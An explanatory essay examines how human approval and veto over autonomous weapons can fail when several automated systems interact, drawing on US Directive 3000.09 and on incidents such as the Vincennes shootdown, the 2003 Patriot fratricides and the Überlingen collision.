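# Keeping human approval effective when autonomous weapons and other automated systems interact

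## What must a human be able to approve or stop?

Many armed forces have policies that require a person to approve an attack before a weapon fires, or at least to be able to stop it. They usually write and test this requirement for one weapon system at a time, but weapons now operate among sensors, software and other weapons that also act automatically, some of which belong to allies or the enemy.

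In an invented example, a surveillance drone films a truck carrying a rocket launcher, parked beside a barn. A fusion program, which merges reports from several sensors into one picture, marks the truck on a map and gives it a number. An operator forty kilometres away watches the video, checks the map and approves an attack. The program sends the truck's number and position to three armed drones. Their software assigns one to dive, one to follow in case the first misses, and one to stay high and film the result. To the operator, this was one decision about one truck, though five machines carried it out.

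The operator gave an *approval*, or sign-off, which is the consent a system must have before it may attack. If the drones were instead going to attack at the end of a twenty-second countdown unless she pressed a button, she would hold a *veto*, the power to stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. *Human override* covers both. A person whose approval the system needs is *in the loop*, and a person who watches a system act and can veto it is *on the loop*. An *engagement* is the use of a weapon against one target or a defined group of targets. The attack on the truck is a *multi-system engagement* because its outcome depends on how several automated systems affect each other.

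The *scope* of an approval is the target, place, time, number of attacks and conditions that it covers. The operator probably meant to approve one strike on this truck, beside this barn, in the next few minutes, and only if nobody was standing near it. The drones received only a number and a position, so the other limits she had in mind could not restrain them.

The scope of an approval is hard to define even when everyone tries. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, so the formation that the commander approved as a target no longer exists. The article argues that if the swarm then hunts for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the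 formation, it has arguably broken the link to the commander's judgment, even if it stays within the area that the commander set.

The *safe state* is the condition a system should enter when something goes wrong. For the three drones, it might be to hold fire and circle. A *fail-safe* design is one in which foreseeable faults lead to that state.

### What happens when nobody answers

Approval and veto differ most when no message arrives from the operator. If she faints, looks away or loses her radio link, a system that needs her approval does not attack, but a system that she can only veto goes ahead.

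In a hypothetical example, an operator judges correctly nine times in ten, and her messages get through either 95 or 50 per cent of the time. Under an approval rule, a wrong attack goes ahead only if she mistakenly approves it and her message gets through. Under a veto rule, a wrong attack goes ahead unless she spots the mistake and her message gets through.

| | Approval needed | Veto only |
|---|---|---|
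| Wrong attack goes ahead, link works 95% of the time | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| Wrong attack goes ahead, link works 50% of the time | 5% | 55% |
| Justified attack does not happen, link works 95% of the time | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| Justified attack does not happen, link works 50% of the time | 55% | 5% |

Requiring human approval and allowing a human veto work similarly when the communication link is good, but have nearly opposite effects when it is bad. Links in war are often bad because someone is deliberately disrupting them. Jamming the radio stops an approval system from firing, so an enemy who wants it to hit the wrong target has to forge a message or fool the operator. A jammed veto system can still fire, and the operator, who is the only check on its mistakes, can no longer stop it.

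The lower half of the table shows why militaries do not choose approval everywhere. Holding fire is a reasonable safe state for a drone hunting trucks, but a poor one for a ship's gun with a missile ten seconds away, because the crew would die if the operator did not respond.

An approval system also becomes something like a veto system once the operator has approved the attack. She may then see a child walk out of the barn, and to withdraw her consent she must stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. *Lost link* (the loss of communication between a system and the person responsible for it) no longer protects anyone at that point, because the drones already have her approval. A rule that puts a person in the loop therefore covers only the time before sign-off, unless the designers add a way to withdraw approval.

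You can't tell which rule applies from the hardware, either. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call to engage or abort, which puts that person in the loop. The drone could run the whole mission by itself, but the people who field it have chosen not to let it. The choice of rule matters more in a group than for a single weapon. If one of the three drones needs approval to proceed and another proceeds unless it is told to stop, a loss of radio contact will stop the first but let the second continue.

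### Who built the other machine

The five machines in the example belong to one force and were designed to work together, an arrangement called *designed cooperation*. Anduril describes its product line this way, as teams of autonomous systems under a single human operator. The designers know what messages the parts will exchange and can test the parts together before using them in combat. Failures are likely to occur where two parts connect, as when the fusion program uses a number to mean "the object now nearest this position", while the drones' software uses it to mean "the truck that the operator saw".

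*Unplanned contact between friendly systems* is different because nobody designed the systems to work together. For example, the radar of a neighbouring brigade's automatic air-defence gun might pick up the three drones flying low and fast towards it. Or the neighbours might switch on a jammer to protect themselves and cut the operator's link just when she wants to withdraw her approval. Each brigade may have tested its own equipment thoroughly and may have a person supervising it, but neither tested how its equipment would interact with the other's. A remedy is available, at least in principle, because both brigades answer to commanders who can make them exchange data and agree on procedures.

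*Contact with an adversary's systems* removes that remedy. The enemy will not provide its equipment for testing, and it will change its behaviour once it learns how the drones respond. It may park a decoy truck by the barn, feed the drones false positions, or work out which signal makes them abandon their target. It may also have weapons that fire automatically when the drones approach, triggering a further automatic response on the operator's side. This exchange could happen without anyone on either side having approved it as a whole.

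Any of these meetings can produce an *emergent failure*, a harmful outcome that comes from the interaction of parts that each worked as specified. The meetings differ in how much anyone could have found out beforehand. One engagement can involve all of them, as when drones cooperate as designed while a friendly jammer and an enemy decoy both act on the drones.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

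The policy that comes up most often in this debate is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. In 2026 the White House ordered a further update within 90 days. The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, though people often think it does. The central sentence of the 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify which levels are appropriate. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

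Official statements have probably contributed to the misunderstanding. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive does not require this, though it may well be current practice. According to the same report, the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

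The directive's definitions make the point plainer. The Department of Defense sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is one meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else itself, including finding and tracking potential targets, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and homing in.
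- An **autonomous weapon system**, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon whose design also lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Just Security roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with having a person in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons with having a person on the loop. The match is loosest for homing missiles. The US Defense Department counts some "fire and forget" missiles that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous, so long as the crew's tactics maximise the chance that only the selected target is in the seeker's view. The operator gives approval at launch, and the definition does not require that anyone be able to call the missile back.

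A "specific target group" is a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, not a general class such as every tank of a given model. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original text, regards this as the most significant clarification in the new one. It rules out the broadest readings of what an operator can "select", but leaves open how to treat a group that scatters after the operator has selected it.

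The directive requires a special review for most autonomous weapons, in which three senior officials must agree before formal development and again before fielding. They approve building or fielding a type of weapon, not a particular attack. Lauren Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, argues that people inside and outside the Defense Department have misunderstood the review. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, called the 2012 version a moratorium, while some department leaders treated it as a bureaucratic barricade. Kahn says the policy neither prohibits nor permits any specific type of system, and only determines when one needs extra scrutiny. Human Rights Watch (2023) found the reissued text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

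Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review if they have no mode meant to work autonomously. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects rather than people. The older text limited the second exemption to defending places and platforms with people in them. Scharre points out that this kept people near the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. The 2023 text allows networked defence, in which the weapon is somewhere else, and lets supervised weapons guard uncrewed vehicles. In both cases, an operator's ability to stop the weapon may come to depend entirely on a communications link.

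The directive does set some limits on design, so Kahn's summary goes slightly too far. Weapons must complete an engagement within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The area limit is new, and Scharre reads the directive's paragraph on these limits as ruling out autonomous weapons without bounds in time and space. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver clause does not mention that paragraph. But testing and training now have to give only "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will keep to its limits, whereas the 2012 text required them to "ensure" it. The limits also apply to each weapon separately, so three drones can each stay within the permitted area and time and still make three attacks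 when the operator intended only one.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, if it lost its link, not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The weapon could still attack targets the operator had selected before the link failed. The 2023 version drops this rule, though many accounts still attribute it to the current directive. The definitions seem to preserve part of its effect, because a drone designed to choose new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and so would need the senior review. That is weaker protection than an express design rule, and it does not help an operator who wants to cancel an attack after the link is lost.

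The directive also defines failure, as a loss of intended function or an inability of "the system" to perform as intended or designed. The causes that the Department of Defense lists are:

- human error and faulty interaction between people and machines;
- malfunctions, software coding errors and degraded communications;
- enemy cyber-attacks or infiltration of the supply chain;
- jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy actions;
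- unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

The department adds that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission, not "never engaging targets".

The list is open-ended and covers contact with an adversary fairly well. It does not name friendly systems that interfere with each other, although "unanticipated situations" could be read to include them. Even so, the definition fits emergent failure poorly, because every system involved may have performed exactly as designed. The directive comes closer when it defines an unintended engagement by its result, as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, whatever the cause. It also comes closer in calling for testing that includes "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", though it does not specify how many systems should be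 tested together.

The truck example shows a further gap. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The surveillance drone is unarmed, and the fusion program is software that fires nothing, though it directs where the armed drones go. Two of the five machines that turned the operator's decision into an attack therefore fall outside the directive, unless the department counts them as parts of a larger weapon system, a term the directive leaves to the department's dictionary to define. Just Security expects the pressure on such definitions to grow as autonomy moves from single weapons into networks of connected platforms.

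Each of these rules applies to a single weapon or type of weapon. But the operator is concerned with the truck, the barn and whoever is standing near it, and what happens to them depends on machines she may not own or know about. What must be true of the whole group of machines for one person's decision to determine the outcome?

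## What went wrong when supervised automatic systems met?

Between 1988 and 2003, supervised automatic systems interacted in four sets of events that officials later investigated. Three involved weapons and one involved civil aircraft. People were watching every time, and most of the equipment worked roughly as its designers intended. The cases show, in places second by second, how a person's decision stopped determining the outcome. They cannot be used to estimate an accident rate, because officials rarely investigate encounters that end harmlessly.

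### An automatic gun and a cloud of decoys

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions with the frigate USS Jarrett two or three miles away. Jarrett's crew had set its Phalanx, a radar-directed 20 mm gun that shoots down missiles at close range, to engage automatically. Missouri then fired chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that gives an incoming missile's radar a false target. According to the US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the gun fired a burst at the chaff and about four rounds struck Missouri. One went through a bulkhead and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

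No account mentions any message between the two ships' machines. The only link between them was a radar reflection. The department attributes the burst to a malfunction, but it also writes that this happened "for some reason" and names no fault. There may have been one, since a gun of this kind should be able to tell a missile from chaff drifting on the wind. If there was no fault, this was a very clear emergent failure, because Missouri's decoys looked like a target to radar, as intended, and Jarrett's gun fired at what its radar took for a target.

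Accounts also differ on what set off the burst. The department places it in the same engagement in which a British destroyer, HMS Gloucester, shot down a real Iraqi missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* puts it later that day, after Gloucester had left. In that version, another British ship, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the others that a missile was probably coming. Missouri's chaff fell between the two American ships, and Jarrett's gun fired. If this is right, there was no missile, and one person's honest mistake about smoke led to friendly fire.

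Jarrett's crew were on the loop. They could have held the gun's fire beforehand, but the burst was short and probably over before anyone could react. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) shows that this type of gun allowed such a hold, since the cruiser USS Vincennes had one in automatic mode with "hold fire" on during its own engagement in 1988. It would be harsh to call Jarrett's choice an operator error, because a crew expecting missiles has good reason to leave its last defence free to act. The crew needed to know that Missouri was about to launch decoys. A signal that stopped the gun firing in that direction would have been better still.

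### One aircraft with two track numbers

The gun on Jarrett fired without human approval, but on Vincennes the captain authorized the launch by turning a key. On 3 July 1988, while also fighting Iranian gunboats, his ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board.

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that joins a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. The ship shared its tracking data with other ships over Link 11, a radio data network on which each aircraft or ship has a track number. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the US military's inquiry, reconstructed the sequence of events from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony, though some of the times are estimates.

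| Time (GMT) | What the machines recorded or exchanged | What people saw, heard or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Vincennes's radar detects an aircraft over Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft share. The ship reports it as track 4474. | Local orders treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator labels it so. |
| 06:48 | The frigate USS Sides reports the same aircraft as 4131. Vincennes's computer matches the two, adopts 4131 and drops 4474. | One operator later remembers noticing the change. |
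| 06:50 | The computer holds only an identification code that civil aircraft use, as military ones can. | An operator reads a military code on a separate display and reports an F-14 fighter. |
| 06:51 | The British destroyer HMS Manchester joins the network and uses 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. | Headquarters agrees to an attack if Vincennes warns the aircraft first. One officer calls out that it may be an airliner. |
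| 06:52 | Someone on Vincennes calls up track 4474 for five seconds. Forty seconds later it disappears from the system. | At 20 miles, the captain decides not to fire yet. |
| 06:53 | The aircraft climbs past 11,000 feet. | From about 15 miles, an operator reports it descending. |
| 06:54 | Two missiles leave at 06:54:22 and hit at 06:54:43, at 13,500 feet. | The captain turns the firing key at 06:54:05. |

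A small feature of the equipment led the operator to identify the airliner as a fighter. To read an aircraft's identification signal, the operator placed a "gate" over it, which set where the equipment listened for a reply. The gate did not move with the aircraft. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost ninety seconds, so the gate stayed over the airfield while the airliner flew away. The weather was carrying signals unusually far that day. Fogarty concluded that the military code could have come from an aircraft on the ground, and that the operator had mistakenly attributed it to the airliner.

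After that, most of the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14. One operator reported that it was descending, and three others on watch supported him, though perhaps not independently of each other. The tapes show that it never descended. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress distorts the evidence to fit what he already expects. Fogarty also thought that the operator might have read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or mixed up the two numbers himself. Meanwhile, Vincennes was sending the correct, rising altitudes to every ship on the network, but its captain, who needed them, was being told different ones by voice.

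Two people were supposed to approve this attack. The captain, Will Rogers, held the firing key, and he had asked his headquarters to concur. But headquarters had no usable live data link and could not check the reports from Vincennes, so it consented based on the same information Rogers had. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent.

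The system also had an *interlock*, a mechanism that blocks an action until set conditions are met. An operator tried more than twenty times to assign the radar beam that guides the missiles, and the system blocked each attempt because an officer at another console was pressing the wrong buttons and had not finished the authorisation sequence. The interlock did not protect the airliner, because it tested whether the crew had entered the commands in order, which had no bearing on whether the aircraft was a fighter. A veto was still possible in the seventeen seconds between the turn of the key and the launch, but nobody had a reason to use it.

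### Did the reused number cause the mistake?

A popular explanation of the disaster blames the track numbers. According to *The Fog of War*, a later account by the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, Rogers asked for an update on 4474, the airliner's old number. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true, but the number now belonged to a US Navy jet.

Fogarty found that no track crossover had occurred, but his finding covers only whether two aircraft shared the number 4131 during the engagement. The later account concerns the number 4474, and Fogarty's timeline includes most of the facts it depends on. Manchester reused 4474, and someone on Vincennes called it up. The aircraft that then appeared was flying at 448 knots. The ship's report after the attack gave its target's speed as 445 knots, although the airliner had been flying at about 385. The closeness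 of the 448 and 445 figures is suggestive, but it may be a coincidence.

The reused track number probably added to the confusion, but the evidence does not support treating it as the whole cause. If Fogarty's timeline has the right minute, track 4474 was gone from the system by about 06:53:45 at the latest. The spoken altitudes went wrong at roughly that time, and the reports of descent continued afterwards. Some of the crew remembered hearing of a descent earlier, at around 20 miles, and a look at the wrong track could explain those reports, but it can't easily explain the later ones. The timeline also does not record the captain's question, although the tapes did not capture what he did at his console.

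The captain of Sides, David Carlson, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner because it was climbing steadily and giving off none of the radar emissions expected from an F-14. He assumed that the crew of Vincennes had more information than he did, so, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept his assessment to himself. The data link sent positions and altitudes automatically, but he would have had to share his assessment by voice.

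The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 report, because they would still have assumed that the aircraft flying straight at them was an enemy. General George Crist, who ran Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system. The evidence seems to favor Crist and Fogarty, since Rogers had already held fire once, at 20 miles, and a climbing aircraft would have given him a reason to do so again. But correct data would not have fixed the problem underlying Crowe's argument. The local rule presumed that an aircraft was hostile until it showed otherwise, and this aircraft's crew probably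 could not hear the warnings.

### Patriot in Iraq

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, the classification itself came from a computer. Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army uses against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In March and April 2003, it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in under two weeks.

The first killed the two-man crew of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The operators saw a symbol for a missile coming towards them. With about a minute to decide, they sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer, got no reply, and fired.

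The inquiry found that the Tornado's identification equipment had most likely lost power without its crew knowing. The battery could send an encrypted query but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that might have served as a backup. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew also lacked the wider picture of who was flying nearby. The person who approved the attack had only the computer's symbol and the lack of a reply to go on, and the lack of a reply proved very little. The inquiry thought that if the battery's crew had waited, the jet's changing path would probably have made the computer reclassify it.

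The next day, the warning receiver in an American F-16 indicated that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar and hurt nobody. Like the Patriot crew the day before, he was in the loop and acted on an automatic warning that did not distinguish friend from enemy.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's later book *Army of None*, a computer showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The system was in automatic mode, and the crew were keeping it from firing only by leaving the launchers on standby. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for an attack, and the system fired, although nobody had ordered a shot. On this account, the crew approved the shot without knowing it, and by the time they could see what was happening,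 it was too late to veto it.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 report that Patriot's electronic identification of friendly aircraft worked poorly and that Patriot units lacked the shared picture of the air that people tended to assume they had. It also found that the system was too automatic and that crews were trained to trust it. Patriot was automated because it had to stop ballistic missiles within seconds, and it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending.

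The board also reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and that some 60 Patriot units were deployed, so a Patriot radar could have observed a friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many chances, even a very unlikely error will sometimes kill someone, and testing one battery against a modest number of aircraft could easily have missed the problem. These figures do not yield a usable accident rate, because nobody counted how many of the observations came close to a launch.

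### Two aircraft and two sets of instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after approaching each other at 36,000 feet. The collision involved no weapons, and both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose devices are designed to cooperate. When two aircraft with TCAS get too close, their devices exchange signals to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other gets an instruction to descend.

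A controller in Zurich was monitoring both aircraft. According to the German accident investigators' 2004 report, he noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS instruction. The Tupolev's crew were already descending on the controller's order, which he then repeated. The aircraft collided while both were descending, and all 71 people on board died.

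The two devices had coordinated a safe solution, but the controller had no display that showed it, so he could have learned of it only from the pilots. The Boeing's crew reported their descent thirteen seconds before impact, but he was busy with another aircraft and did not hear them. He could have withdrawn his order at any point before that. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction in the cockpit and could have disregarded the order.

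In a sense, the human override worked here, because a crew followed a controller's order against the advice of an automatic system. But the order overrode only one of two coordinated instructions. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, they would have separated. If neither aircraft had carried it, the Boeing would have had no reason to descend, and the Tupolev would probably have passed beneath it. Either source of instructions was safe enough if everyone followed it, and the aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS.

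The investigators listed the Tupolev crew's failure to follow TCAS among the immediate causes. But they also found that the rules on what to do were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Tupolev's manual gave great weight to the controller's instructions. The controller was working alone because his company had for years let the second person rest during quiet nights. Maintenance had taken his visual collision alert out of service and disrupted the telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his screen and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through. Under international rules adopted since then, pilots are to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instructions.

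### Operators, interfaces and missing links

Operator error was the first explanation offered for Vincennes. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that the inquiry would fault the crew and clear Aegis. The crew did make serious mistakes. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on reports that the aircraft was descending and did not look at the display in front of him, which showed it climbing. But operator error does not explain why several trained people made compatible errors within a few minutes. It also fits some of the other cases poorly. Jarrett's crew chose a defensible setting, and the Tornado inquiry judged that the Patriot crew met the standards of their training, which had not prepared them for false alarms.

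Poor interfaces explain more of what went wrong. Vincennes's large screens showed each track's position, course and speed, but could not display its altitude in real time. The captain was using his screen for the gunboats and depended on what others told him. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the screens and making the identification gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe, in the same review, wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, but asked for more work on how it presented information to people in a hurry. Those positions are compatible only if a system can perform as designed without suiting the people who use it.

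The organisation around the equipment also mattered. Rogers had rearranged his crew for the Gulf so that one trusted officer both advised him on the air picture and spoke to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer took over the post whose holder might have checked the reports. Fogarty judged that the extra duties had weakened the adviser's ability to assess the aircraft for himself. The understaffed Zurich control room is a similar case, as is the Patriot battery that went to war before its communications equipment arrived.

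*Machine Failing*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, traces the problem back to procurement. It argues that militaries usually buy software in a fixed sequence, from requirements through design and coding to testing, and that the people who will operate it get to comment only near the end, when changes are expensive. This produces confusing interfaces and leaves some hazards undiscovered and others known but never fixed. The article cites an estimate, from a study of military aviation mishaps, that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, recalls that an early control panel the Army had already paid for and fielded was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings.

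The article's clearest case is a different Patriot failure, in which a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991. Its software lost timing precision if it ran for too long without a restart. Engineers knew about the flaw and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long. They might have learned otherwise by asking the crews. The case is good evidence that distance between programmers and operators can kill people, but weaker evidence that the purchasing sequence makes accidents more likely in general. The article describes this sequence as typical of military software, so it must also have produced many systems that worked, and comparing a few chosen cases cannot separate its effect from everything else.

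Procurement also explains failures in a single machine better than failures that arise when machines interact, because each machine's buyer could ask its users, but there were no users of the combination to ask. Consulting Vincennes's operators better might have produced a gate that followed the aircraft. It is less clear whom Phalanx's designers should have consulted about Missouri's decoys, or who was the customer for the combination of a Patriot battery and an F-16's warning receiver.

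Of these explanations, only missing links between systems fits all four cases, at least in part. Jarrett's gun received no warning of the decoys, and the Patriot battery had no wider air picture. The Zurich controller could not see the maneuvers that the two TCAS units had coordinated. Vincennes had a link, but it did not carry Carlson's judgment, and headquarters could not use it at all. Connecting everything would still not be enough, because on Vincennes the network itself reassigned an old track number during the engagement.

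A similar failure occurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that, according to the Navy's investigation, a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on a contact that others had treated as an incoming missile. So the right information was on the network, at least by then, but it had not reached the people who were firing in a form that would stop them.

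### Was the control real?

One response to such cases is that the human control was never worth much. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and looked closely at four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. At least 89 militaries use systems of this kind. Bode and Watts argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it, a job that is small but impossibly complex. They also think that decades of this practice have quietly led governments to accept such a role as normal.

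Bode and Watts set out three conditions for meaningful control over a particular attack. The operator must understand how the system picks its targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around her, and be able to question the machine's conclusion instead of over-trusting it. They would add the ability to abort. These conditions were hard to meet in the Tornado case, where the crew had a minute and almost nothing with which to question the symbol on their screen. The first was also missing on Vincennes, where the operator did not realise where his identification gate was pointing.

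The third fits Vincennes badly, though, because the crew's problem was closer to the reverse of over-trust. The computer had the correct altitude, but people believed each other instead. They needed a quick way to compare the machine's evidence with what their colleagues were saying, without leaving their other tasks. A rule telling operators to be more sceptical of their machines would not have saved the airliner. And since Bode and Watts looked closely only at systems that had failed, their evidence shows that human control can be meaningless in specific attacks, but not how often operators of air defence systems catch a mistake in time.

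Training alone will not fix this. A better-trained controller in Zurich would still have had no display of the TCAS instructions, and Jarrett's crew could not have learned from any amount of practice that Missouri was about to fire decoys. Each encounter had a safeguard that someone could reasonably have cited beforehand as proof that a human or a fallback rule was in charge.

| Encounter | Safeguard | Why it did not work |
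|---|---|---|
| Jarrett and Missouri, 1991 | The crew could stop the automatic gun. | The burst was short, and no known signal identified the decoys as friendly. |
| Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988 | The captain had to approve, and headquarters had to agree. | Both relied on the same mistaken reports. |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | The crew had to approve after an electronic identity check. | The jet did not answer, and the crew had no other way to identify it. |
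| F-16 and Patriot radar, 2003 | The pilot had to decide to fire. | His warning receiver presented a friendly radar as a threat. |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | The crew kept the launchers on standby. | An order to make them ready left the automatic mode free to fire. |
| Überlingen, 2002 | A controller and two coordinated TCAS units watched for collisions. | One crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. |

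## How can every system obey the rule while the group breaks it?

Even if no weapon in a force ever fires without an approval, the force can still attack something that no person approved attacking. The rule covers only the messages a weapon receives, and several other machines stand between those messages and the objects and people the weapon hits.

Let *object(n, t)* be the thing that track number *n* refers to at time *t*. An operator who approves track *n* at time *t₁* consents to an attack on *object(n, t₁)*, but a weapon that acts on her approval at time *t₂* attacks *object(n, t₂)*. The rule guarantees only that someone approved *n*. It protects what she did not approve attacking only if these two objects are the same, and a force can follow the rule perfectly even if no machine ensures that they are.

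### One number, two vehicles

In the example of the truck beside the barn, three of the machines could have these reasonable specifications. If the fusion program's sensors can't tell two vehicles apart, it must merge their tracks, keep the older number and follow whatever moves away. The operator's console must send out the track number on her screen when she presses the button. A drone may attack a track only if it holds an approval less than five minutes old, and it must aim at that track's latest position.

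| Time | At the barn | In the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The truck is parked. A farmer's van is approaching. | The truck is track 27 and the van is track 31. |
| 14:01:30 | Nothing changes. | The operator approves an attack on track 27. |
| 14:02:10 | The van pulls up close beside the truck. | The program merges the two tracks and keeps the number 27. |
| 14:02:50 | The truck backs into the barn and the van drives off. | The program follows the moving vehicle as track 27. |
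| 14:03:40 | The van is on the road, 400 metres away. | A drone finds a valid approval for track 27 and attacks. |

All three machines met their specifications, but the drone hit a farmer whom nobody had approved as a target. Renumbering can cause the same harm as merging. If the program had dropped the number 27 and reused it for another vehicle, the old approval would have applied to that vehicle. On Vincennes, the airliner's old number was similarly reassigned to a Navy jet.

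No fusion program can always separate two vehicles in a poor image, and merging them is sensible on a map, where a reader would otherwise see two marks for what may be one truck. Merging becomes dangerous only when another machine uses the number to identify an approved target. The missing requirement concerns the program and the drone together, not just the program, so a team specifying either one could easily leave it out.

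*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes a real accident of this form at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told to make the computer respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving every control as it was. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer kept the water at a low flow, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. No component had failed, but leaving the controls alone was safe only if the plant was not partway through another change.

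Leveson also discusses an American Airlines jet that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot wanted a radio beacon called Rozo, which his chart marked as R. In the flight computer, R meant a different beacon, near Bogotá, and he needed to type Rozo's full name to select it. He typed R, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. The chart and the computer were each usable alone, and the mistake was using the chart's label in the computer.

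Leveson concludes that safety is a property of a whole system, while reliability can be a property of one part. An engineer can test how often a valve opens on command, but can't call it safe without knowing what it is connected to. Similarly, a test can show that a drone never attacks without an approval, without showing whether the approval still reflects what the operator intended.

### Approvals that go out of date

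Even if track 27 stays attached to the right truck, the operator's reasons for approving the attack may no longer apply. This can happen when something she relied on changes between approval and attack, and the weapon can't detect the change or has no instruction to look for it. Suppose the launcher's crew climb out and surrender. The drone compares the truck with its stored image, finds a match and continues the attack.

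A person can sometimes catch such a change very late. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an American attack on a mobile radar in Serbia in April 1999. An F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at coordinates from an operations centre and watched through the camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. He could do this because he had a live picture and working controls until the end. An operator with one video feed and several weapons in flight may lack both for most of the weapons.

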